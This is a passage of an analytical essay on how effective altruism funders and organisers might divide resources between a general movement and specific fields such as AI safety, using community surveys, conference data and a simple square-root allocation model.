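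The case is strongest for AI safety, though the idea came from outside effective altruism (EA), and Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to work on advanced AI in 2000. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how three core ideas, effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, drew several communities together, and it includes career advice and web forums among the ways the ideas spread. EA supplied much of both, as well as organisers, several of whom went on to build the field's training programmes. In MacAskill's sympathetic paraphrase, even people who regard EA as finished may grant that it recognised AI's importance about ten years before everyone else.

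Suppose that without EA the AI safety field had been half its actual size in 2022. Growing at 25 per cent a year, it would have needed about three years to reach its actual 2022 size. The delay might have been shorter, because ChatGPT would have attracted many people anyway, but it would have been longer if few people had been ready to train them.

Robinson's three examples are also all successes. A fair record would include the problems that EA publicised but that never developed into fields. All three causes were established in EA by the mid-2010s, when the movement was small and still looking for its priorities. MacAskill writes that very few people in EA now try to identify new areas that deserve attention. The record is therefore good evidence that such a movement can help start fields, but weaker evidence that today's EA will start another.

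Robinson gives a more recent example of causes helping each other. AI safety advocates have asked experienced animal advocates how to approach regulation and how to get AI companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily. He thinks the two groups would probably not have worked together without EA. *Corporate campaigns work* describes the method AI safety advocates could learn, in which some advocates build professional relationships with companies and suggest improvements, while others use petitions, protests and bad publicity against companies that refuse.

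AI campaigners could have learned much the same from environmentalists or trade unions, so EA's contribution was probably a quick introduction to people they already trusted. It is also unclear how well the method transfers. A supermarket that switches to cage-free eggs pays a little more for them, whereas an AI company that delays a model may lose its lead to a rival. The advice could still help with demands that are easier to meet, such as publishing the results of safety tests.

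### What a general movement costs

People who keep their options open learn less about any one subject. A reader who replied to MacAskill pointed out that most of the world's biggest charities are over fifty years old, and warned against rushing experienced people in AI or animal welfare on to the next cause. Someone who has spent ten years persuading food companies to change knows which executives keep their word. That knowledge wouldn't help her in a new field, and her successor would need years to acquire it.

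The movement also makes judgements about fields in which most of its members aren't trained. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared EA's work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how EAs understand and justify their giving, and that EAs' ambitions to direct how knowledge is produced are contested. Robinson himself concedes part of this, worrying that EA has been too insular and perhaps dismissive of outside experts.

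Concrete work gives quicker feedback. One reader of Koehler's memo thought this was the biggest reason to put more effort into particular fields, and pointed out that it was not on her list. The reader wrote that people can easily argue about EA in the abstract and fool themselves into thinking they are doing good, while work on an actual problem builds expertise and keeps them in touch with reality. For example, an engineer testing a new mask finds out within days whether it leaks, while an organiser debating how much of a syllabus to give to AI may never find out whether she was right. This advantage is smaller in AI safety, where researchers learn quickly whether an experiment worked but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

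A general movement spends part of its time managing its own disagreements. Koehler considered the complaint that EA has so many competing interests and theories of how to do good that working with it is exhausting. She sympathised, and suspected that this was motivating some people without their realising it, but thought it a mostly weak reason to leave. Any field that does something important will also attract people with competing interests, though probably fewer at first. She added that if the trouble comes from running EA as a community, organisers could make it less of a community and still keep its range of causes.

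Another reader of the memo suggested that EA's online programmes offer introductory courses in particular causes alongside the general one. This would recover some of the specialist knowledge with little effort, since a student could compare two problems after taking a course on each, rather than after a week's reading on each.

### Whether the umbrella still asks an open question

All the arguments for the umbrella assume that its members actually compare causes. The former CEA staff member who criticised its branding strategy in 2026 doubts this, and thinks EA groups mostly lead people towards answers the organisers have already reached, so "How can I do the most good?" is no longer an open question.

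The criticism is more credible because it comes from a former manager of CEA's community-building grants. The manager judged grants mainly by case studies of group members who had gone on to potentially impactful jobs, and now thinks this was a mistake. Group organisers often gave members individual career advice, so they had an incentive to steer people towards jobs that the funder would recognise. The former manager would be wary of sending students to a university careers counsellor whose job depended on the students entering particular professions. The manager found it hard to say how much the incentive had changed the advice, and suspected, but didn't know, that funders still commonly judge groups this way.

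They also described a slower process that needs no funder. Others in the movement see people who accept EA's principles but not its usual conclusions as less committed, so these people get fewer opportunities, feel less at home and drift away. Those who remain agree with one another more. Organisers who try to raise attendance will find it easiest to attract people who already agree with the usual conclusions, which makes the problem worse.

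CEA's policies are some evidence on the other side. Robinson explains that its staff judge applicants to EA Global by how well they understand EA's principles and act on them. They admit people from a range of causes, including unusual ones if the applicant can make a case for the work. The one recent exception he mentions was a 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area that CEA devoted to global catastrophic risks, partly because of its funder's priorities. CEA dropped the theme the following year.

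The former manager gives CEA credit for this policy but considers it a limited fix to a system that works against its aim. It is hard to tell whether an applicant understands the principles or has only read the right books and picked up the right phrases. One reader of Robinson's post thought the principles were too vague to show what CEA would do differently because of them.

According to Robinson's 2024 description, the first three weeks of the introductory course used global health to show how much charities differ and animal welfare to extend students' concern beyond people like themselves. The next three weeks covered longtermism, the risks of AI and the thesis that this may be the most important century in history. Less common causes and the importance of thinking for oneself came last. The course therefore presented global health and animal welfare mainly as illustrations of a principle,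 and AI as a conclusion. A designer who wanted to avoid steering students could put the last weeks first, or vary the order of the causes between groups and see whether students' conclusions changed.

CEA's 2023 conferences leaned the same way. The last column converts Robinson's figures for the main stages to shares of the whole programme.

| Subject | Share of content on particular causes | Share of all main-stage content |
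|---|---|---|
| Questions common to several causes | – | 33% |
| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |

A lopsided programme doesn't prove that the comparison was biased. If AI is the most pressing problem, an impartial movement should give it the most time. MacAskill's analogy is Y Combinator, which will invest in a start-up in any industry if it expects enough profit. He thinks that about 90 per cent of its recent companies work on AI, though the only first-hand source he could find said over half in early 2024.

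Robinson's account of how CEA chooses its emphasis is more troubling than the percentages. CEA considers its staff's opinions and its main funder's priorities, but it has also tended to defer to people in important roles at EA organisations. Robinson worries that this creates an echo chamber. If leaders surveyed at an invitation-only meeting favour existential risk, the organisers may invite more people who work on it to the next meeting, and their answers will then seem to confirm the first survey. He rejects the alternative of copying the whole membership's priorities, because members haven't all thought equally hard about the question.

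People inside EA also face incentives against honest comparison. In the discussion of *Doing prioritization better*, a Rethink Priorities post on how EAs compare causes, Jeyapragasan wrote that people in the movement have strong social reasons to hold certain beliefs and work at certain organisations, since their friends voice disapproval at once, while the people or animals they could have helped more will never complain.

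Mjreard reports one response, that AI career changes were always, to some degree, the main measure of success and that saying so openly is more honest. Mjreard replies that organisers arguably wanted people to do the most good, and AI was a best guess at how. A student with an exceptional gift for animal advocacy might have done more good in that field than in AI, or might have found a mistake in the argument for prioritising AI.

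If a funder would be disappointed to see a talented recruit finish an EA course and choose to work on farmed animals, she should follow the former manager's advice to fund an AI safety course and advertise it as one. She gains little by having students compare causes when she has already chosen the answer, and they may feel misled. If she would be pleased with the recruit's choice, a general EA group can offer a comparison of causes that an AI safety course can't, but only if the organisers' next grant doesn't depend on which cause their members choose.

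### Comparing causes without a mass movement

A few researchers could perhaps compare causes while everyone else joined a field. This has precedents. One reader of *Doing prioritization better* recalled that GiveWell started by looking at several kinds of charity, found little evidence for popular ones such as education, and soon settled on global poverty, though the reader thought it might have settled too quickly. Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell as a small staff choosing causes for one wealthy couple, and went on to direct far more money than most movements raise.

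Few people do research comparing causes now. Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025, EA organisations put only 2 per cent of their priority-setting effort into comparing specific projects across causes. About 9 per cent went to comparing causes as a whole, mostly at one Oxford institute, and most of the rest went to finding the best project within a single cause. The movement has thousands of members, but that has evidently not led it to do much of this research.

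In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that puts the small-team approach into practice. Donors pool their money, and the researchers divide it among existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. They first estimate how much good each fund does with an additional dollar and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more. Then they score the funds under several worldviews, which are sets of assumptions about, for instance, how much a year of a chicken's suffering counts against a year of human life, how much the distant future matters, and how far to avoid gambles. If a worldview includes a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe soon, the researchers cut the score of every fund unrelated to AI risk by 10 per cent. They combine the worldviews into one recommended split using up to nine methods, some of which resemble bargaining between people who disagree.

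Unlike in a conference debate, critics can see each assumption and change it. A donor who thinks the researchers overvalue chickens can enter a lower figure in an online quiz and get a different split. Rethink Priorities also uses the exercise to argue against putting everything into one cause, which it thinks would require extreme confidence about both ethics and the effects of one's actions.

But a small team has fewer people to notice its biases. In a reply to Rethink Priorities, one reader objected that half of the researchers had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. The reader had asked the AI model Claude to rank the team's interests, so the details may be wrong. Still, a broad community would make such an imbalance less likely, or at least easier to correct. The team also has to raise its own money, because the fund charges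 no fees and Rethink Priorities relies on individual donors to pay for the research behind it.

The method also doesn't find new causes. To enter the model, a fund must already exist, work in an area the researchers can vet, and have effects they can estimate from available data. Funds for work on nuclear weapons policy and lead poisoning qualify, and Rethink Priorities plans to add climate change and the protection of democracy. The initial list had no fund for the welfare of digital minds, the sort of problem Koehler and MacAskill fear will lack sponsors. Someone has to work on a problem like that for years before the model can include it.

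Someone then has to act on the results. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round distributed more than $700,000. That is less than half a per cent of the $200 million budget that the recommended split assumes. Many larger donors can't follow the recommendation because they have set their money aside for one cause. In the discussion of *Doing prioritization better*, one of the people behind the post said that few institutions are well placed to compare causes or have the remit to do so, but thought existing organisations could do much more of it if they decided it was valuable.

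One large funder that took the findings seriously would solve most of the problem of redirecting money. Careers are harder to redirect than donations, because a biologist who reads that her field has fallen in the rankings needs retraining, contacts and a reason to trust the people who did the ranking. Researchers could reach her through a careers service instead of a movement. 80,000 Hours was the obvious candidate until it shifted its focus to AI, which leaves smaller services such as Probably Good, and CEA's groups and conferences.

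## Setting the split and deciding when to change it

Koehler and Zabel wanted to move resources towards particular fields but didn't say how much. People who run and fund EA organisations have since given numerical answers to some related questions. A funder can use those answers and some simple arithmetic to choose a starting split.

### What people inside the movement recommend

In August 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting for people who shape EA's community building, surveyed 45 invitees, of whom 41 replied. On average, respondents wanted 68.3 per cent of EA's resources over the next five years to go to direct work on problems, 23.5 per cent to community and field-building, and 8.3 per cent to comparing causes. Their answers for community and field-building varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. If those answers roughly followed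 a bell curve, about a third of respondents gave figures below 11 or above 36 per cent.

The 23.5 per cent combines general community building with field-building, so a funder can't use it to decide how to divide money between them. The organisers addressed that choice more directly when they asked whether "we" should focus more on building particular fields than on building EA. The average answer was 4.7 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), which is mild support for fields. Several respondents said they were considering what to do next from the current position.

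The invitees included Koehler, Zabel, MacAskill, Robinson and Jeyapragasan, so the survey partly repeats arguments they had already made in public. In a separate anonymous survey, 23 invitees rated how much their organisation ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy on priorities. The average was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for CEA. A funder should therefore not treat the 41 replies as independent.

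Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, sent another survey that year to 54 AI safety experts, of whom 19 replied. They warned that the answers represent the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff know well. They asked what share of EA's money and talent should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, assuming it currently received 30 per cent. The answers ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent. About eight respondents wanted to pace spending because they expected good opportunities for another five to ten years, while others thought the next few months or the next two years mattered most.

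Most of these experts thought that engaging with EA generally improves people's AI safety work. Most also thought that EA-branded organisations should drop the brand if they want to contribute to AI safety. An organisation could act on both views by teaching careful prioritisation under a different name.

A year later, 25 people at the next forum answered many of the same questions, according to *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025).

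| Statement | Forum invitees, 2023 (average out of 7) | AI safety experts, 2023 | Forum attendees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety work should include many more people who are not into EA | 5.7 | Strong support, especially from governance specialists | Strongest agreement of all |
| The top 20 universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups | 5.4 | Most agreed | Agreed, with very little dissent |
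| AI safety should adopt some EA principles as a core part of the field | 4.6 | Divided | Agreed on average, many neutral |
| EA should promote AI safety more than its other ideas | No consensus | Divided | Slightly more disagreement than agreement |

Support for the last statement fell by more than a point between the two forums, the only statistically significant change. Moss and Sleegers caution that the fall may reflect a change in who attended, since the 2024 organisers chose people with branding and funding decisions in mind.

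The same caution applies to the forums' figures for AI. Respondents in 2023 wanted 47 per cent of EA's work to go towards reducing existential risk from AI, while respondents in 2024 gave AI 26.8 per cent of the money. But the later survey listed more causes and asked specifically about financial resources. Individual answers for AI ranged from about 5 to 45 per cent. Attendees had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and one of them, McCurdy, found it very hard and rushed.

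Attendees also valued a new community member with the potential of a typical junior hire at an average of about $2 million. If a funder believed this, nearly any recruitment project would look worthwhile, so the figure is little help in choosing between them. Another attendee was especially wary of the average because people had come up with their numbers in minutes.

*Community Polls for the Community* (Aldred, 2025) put the forum's questions to anyone on the EA Forum. Voters were self-selected and most of the polls closed early by mistake, so the comments are more useful than a tally would be. One commenter thought the case for building EA required AI to arrive after 2030, but did not require it to arrive after 2040. Another agreed, and knew people who had gone into AI safety full-time less than a year after discovering the issue through EA. If that is common, the earlier model of one recruit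 gives the specialist too large a head start.

### An illustrative allocation rule

The surveys report opinions about averages. To turn her own opinion into a split, a funder also needs to judge how quickly each strategy runs out of good uses for money. For simplicity, the rule below assumes that results rise with the square root of spending, so that four times the money achieves twice as much. Nobody has measured whether this is true.

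Let *F* be the money spent on a field, *G* the money spent on the general movement, and *a* how much more the field achieves with the same sum. Then:

Total value = *a*√*F* + √*G*

An extra dollar adds *a*/(2√*F*) in the field and 1/(2√*G*) in the general movement. The funder can do better by moving money to whichever is larger, so the two are equal at the best split, where *F*/*G* = *a*². With *a* = 1.5, the field should get 2.25 times as much as the movement, or $6.9 million of a $10 million budget.

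| Field's productivity relative to the movement (*a*) | Best split of $10 million, field to movement | Value lost by an even split | Value lost by giving everything to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.0m to $5.0m | none | 29% |
| 1.5 | $6.9m to $3.1m | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | $8.0m to $2.0m | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | $9.0m to $1.0m | 11% | 5% |

A funder who is unsure whether *a* is 1 or 2 loses little by splitting the money roughly evenly, and risks more by giving it all to one side. The value of *a* depends on her ethics as well as the evidence. If she cares only about AI, for example, she gives an EA group no credit for producing a malaria researcher.

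The rule applies to everyone's combined spending, but a donor controls only her own. Suppose other funders spend $90 million a year on the field and $20 million on the general movement, and she has $10 million to add. If she thinks the field is twice as productive, the best split of the combined $120 million is $96 million to $24 million, so she should give $6 million to the field and $4 million to the movement. If *a* is below about 1.7, she should give everything to the movement, because the field already has more than its share. If *a* is above about 2.2, she should give everything to the field. A donor who is small compared with the others will usually do best by funding only one, even if she thinks both deserve support.

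### When the rule fails

The best split depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If doubling the money always doubled the results, the funder should put everything into the more productive strategy, however small the difference. If results instead rise with spending to the power of 0.8, which is close to proportional, an *a* of 1.5 means giving the field $8.8 million. With a power of 0.2, the field gets $6.2 million. Returns on AI safety courses may be nearly constant while there are plenty of applicants, but diminish sharply once graduates outnumber the jobs.

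Fixed costs can make a sensible-looking compromise useless. Suppose the budget is again $10 million and *a* is 1.5, but the general movement needs $2 million for staff and premises before it can help anyone. The funder should then raise the movement's share from $3.1 million to about $4.5 million, because only the money above $2 million produces results. But if the fixed cost is more than about $3.1 million, she should give the movement nothing and put the whole budget into the field. This applies only if no one else already covers the fixed costs. A donor who adds to CEA's budget is mostly paying for extra activity, while a donor who starts a new movement in another country has to pay the fixed costs as well.

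The rule also treats the two strategies as separate, though each can bring people into the other. EA groups have produced founders of AI safety programmes, and some people have joined EA after being in an AI safety group. If the general movement also supplies the field with recruits worth half a unit of good for every unit it does directly, it is 1.5 times as productive as it looked. A funder who had set *a* at 1.5 should then divide her money evenly. A survey of the field's new staff would help her estimate this effect.

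### One organisation or several

A funder has to choose who runs the programmes as well as how much each gets. If one organisation runs both, its leaders can move staff between them quickly. The 80,000 Hours podcast is one example of a quick shift. In the discussion of *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, a member of staff said that about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 focused on AI, and that under the new strategy the organisation planned to raise the share to about 80 per cent over two years. But listeners interested in global health can then lose most of the episodes that interest them because of a decision about AI.

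Several readers would have preferred 80,000 Hours to start a separate AI brand and keep the existing one for all causes. Koehler, who led its website, replied that the team was still considering a second site but leaned towards changing the existing one, because the shift was urgent and a new site would take time to find an audience. One reader thought the choice should depend on which gap another organisation could fill more easily. 80,000 Hours already had staff who could advise on AI, so newcomers might find it easier to offer general advice than to match its AI advice.

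Another reader suggested a test that funders can use more widely. Some services naturally have only one provider, such as the EA Forum or a university's EA group, and whoever runs them has a stronger duty to serve every cause. Careers advice can have several providers, so one of them can specialise without closing off the others. (This works only if someone pays for the others.)

Separate organisations can share accountants, payroll and offices, which saves money and leaves each free to set its own strategy. Sharing a board is riskier, because one group of trustees can redirect both programmes and a scandal that reaches the board affects both. 80,000 Hours has left Effective Ventures, which it shared with CEA, and appointed its own boards.

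Conferences are harder to divide than organisations. The 2023 forum's invitees leaned against replacing all three EA Global conferences with conferences on particular causes (an average of 3.1 out of 7). But a general conference is only worth attending if enough people there share your interest. Before applying to a conference in Boston, one global health specialist asked the organisers how many attendees would focus on global health. They estimated about 10 per cent, which he took to mean 100 to 150 people. He would have had doubts about going if there were half as many. If AI safety had its own conference as well, the general one could reserve more places for other causes. A separate conference would also reach people who don't think of EA as a place to discuss AI. One person at EA Global in London in 2023 had gone only because someone suggested it after an AI safety fellowship.

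The AI safety experts supported separate student groups at the top 20 universities but were unsure about the top 100. That cutoff is reasonable because a smaller university may have only one capable organiser.

Tom Barnes suggested that, in the longer term, EA and AI safety should grow into new areas instead of into each other, though he called this very uncertain. AI safety would expand among people who already work in AI and machine learning, while EA would expand in other causes and as a movement for its own principles. EA's relationship with AI safety would eventually resemble its relationship with global health, a field that has its own institutions and would survive without EA. One reader estimated that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, when development assistance for health came to nearly $70 billion.

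AI safety recruitment is still a long way from that, since it depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Barnes's proposal would also leave some people with worse options in the meantime. People interested in the welfare of digital minds have few other organisations to go to, whereas people in global health who find EA too focused on AI have many. A funder who likes the proposal could begin by paying for AI safety events that machine learning researchers organise themselves, and for EA outreach on causes that AI has crowded out.

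### A student organiser with one year

Suppose a student can spend 300 hours on organising before she graduates, and every group takes 100 hours of finding rooms, advertising and training facilitators. Running one group leaves her 200 hours for its members, while running two leaves 100 hours to divide between both. Under the square-root rule, running both is no better than running one even if they are equally productive, and worse if one is more productive, so she should choose one.

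Her choice should depend first on what the university already has. If it has a good EA group and no AI safety group, and she knows enough machine learning, she should start an AI safety group. If it has only an AI safety group, she should start an EA group. If it has neither, she should follow McCurdy's advice to run the group she would be better at, and send students to free online courses for the other.

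EA group organisers now have to find careers advice that covers several causes. After 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI, an organiser at the University of Chicago said the group would probably stop sending new members there. Staff at 80,000 Hours suggested giving students a list of advisers, including Probably Good. An organiser elsewhere described an addition that needs fewer resources, in which every participant in the introductory course has two one-on-one conversations with a mentor, the second based on a career-planning worksheet.

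She won't learn within a year whether anyone's career changed. By spring she can count how many people finished the course and how many applied for another course, a placement or a job. If nobody has agreed to run the group next year, she would do better to spend her last 50 hours finding a successor than running the course again.

### A foundation with a ten-year budget

A foundation with $100 million can pay fixed costs in several places, so it has more reason to support both strategies. Suppose it plans to give $10 million a year and thinks that field-building is 1.5 times as productive. If it were the only funder, it would give fields $6.9 million and the general movement $3.1 million. If others spent the invented amounts described above, it would give everything to the movement, because they would already have overfunded the field by its standards. It should do a separate calculation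 for biosecurity, because a large AI budget doesn't show whether biosecurity courses are short of money.

The foundation should also ask how other funders will respond. If it gives CEA $3 million and Coefficient Giving then reduces its own grant by the same amount, CEA has no more money than before, and the foundation has in effect funded whatever Coefficient does with the savings, which could easily be AI safety. CEA would still benefit from depending less on one donor. If the foundation also wants more activity, it should agree on the total budget with Coefficient before making the grant, or support groups that Coefficient doesn't fund.

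The foundation could set a ten-year budget but commit money for only three years at a time, keeping about a fifth of the total unallocated for new fields or emergencies. It should promise grantees at least a year's notice before it stops paying, since they need time to find another donor or help staff move to other jobs. Respondents to the 2024 survey thought EA should spend about 12 per cent of its financial resources a year, with answers from 5 to 25 per cent. Spending 12 per cent of the remaining balance each year would use up 47 per cent of a fund in five years, ignoring investment returns. That is close to the 50 per cent the foundation would spend in equal instalments. If the foundation expects advanced AI soon, it can bring the AI grants forward without changing the rest of the schedule.

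### Signs that should change the split

Small changes of opinion don't justify moving money. If the foundation raises its estimate of *a* from 1.5 to 2, the field's best share of $10 million rises from $6.9 million to $8 million, but moving the money adds less than 1 per cent to the value achieved. Laying off staff and closing groups could easily lose more than that. A large mistake, however, is worth correcting. If the foundation had set *a* at 2 and the movement was in fact twice as productive as the field, keeping the old split would lose 20 per cent of the achievable value every year.

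The foundation should therefore look for signs of a large mistake. The thresholds below are only suggestions, and a funder should adjust them before seeing the data.

| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of those who finish field training have no relevant job or placement a year later | The field has more recruits than it can use | Pay for managers, mentors and new employers before more outreach |
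| Four in five recruits say they would have entered the field anyway | Outreach adds few people | Try a less well-known field or harder-to-reach professions |
| Nearly all members of a general group adopt its organisers' favourite cause, whatever they preferred at first | Members may not be comparing causes freely | Change how the funder judges the group, or openly fund a field programme |
| Skilled people want to work on a neglected problem but have no employer | A new field may be ready to start | Use the unallocated money for a first organisation |
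| The general movement would have to close major programmes if one donor left | It depends too much on that donor | Offer a multi-year grant and help it find others |

Some of these signs can mislead. Trained people may struggle to find jobs in every field during a recession, and members may adopt the organisers' cause because the arguments for it are good. The foundation should investigate after one bad year and change the budget after two in a row. It should also check whether the alternative has the same problem, since moving money from one crowded field to another would achieve nothing.

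### Committing in advance to a reversal

80,000 Hours faces a harder version of this problem because it has put nearly all its new work into one cause. When it announced the change, it said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it didn't name any thresholds. One reader asked it to promise publicly to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a certain number of billions a year, or if models failed to reach a certain benchmark by 2030, but left the numbers blank. The promise was meant to reassure people who work on other causes that AI safety wouldn't take over EA irreversibly.

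A promise of this kind would make it harder for 80,000 Hours to explain away bad news. By 2030 many of its staff will have joined because of the AI strategy, and they may find reasons to continue whatever happens. But the conditions are hard to choose. Investment could fall because of a financial crisis while the technology kept improving. A model might also pass a benchmark and still be unable to do most people's jobs. Another reader had made a similar complaint about the forecasting question 80,000 Hours cited in its announcement, and the organisation agreed that the question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI.

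AGI timeline forecasts are too unstable to use alone. According to Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of a podcast episode by Wiblin, forecasters brought their dates forward sharply after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then pushed them back as the models' limits became clear. An organisation that followed each change would have reversed its strategy twice in about a year.

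Keeping an open mind means accepting some instability, but too much would make the work impossible. Koehler pointed out, in reply to Mjreard's criticism of the new strategy, that people and organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal on the way to doing good. A careers adviser can't build up knowledge of AI policy jobs if she expects to drop the subject when the next forecast comes out.

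A useful commitment would therefore set a date, require more than one kind of evidence, and specify a partial change. For example, 80,000 Hours could commit to reviewing its strategy at the end of 2030. If AI still can't do most remote professional work by then, and the median forecast from a named panel has been later than 2045 for two years, it would spend at least a third of its research time on other causes from the following summer. It could add a condition unrelated to timelines, such as a fall in the number of people who take AI safety jobs because of its advice, in case AI remains urgent but 80,000 Hours is no longer much help.

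80,000 Hours would also have to remain able to reverse course. Its old articles on nuclear war and global health will become outdated, and the researchers who could revise them will find other work. Employing one person to keep the most important pages current and stay in touch with experts would cost far less than rebuilding the programme in 2031. Koehler accepted that the organisation's reputation might suffer if AI progressed slowly, though she thought slower progress would be better for the world. Its new boards could reduce that damage by publishing the conditions now and asking an outsider to judge whether the organisation has met them.
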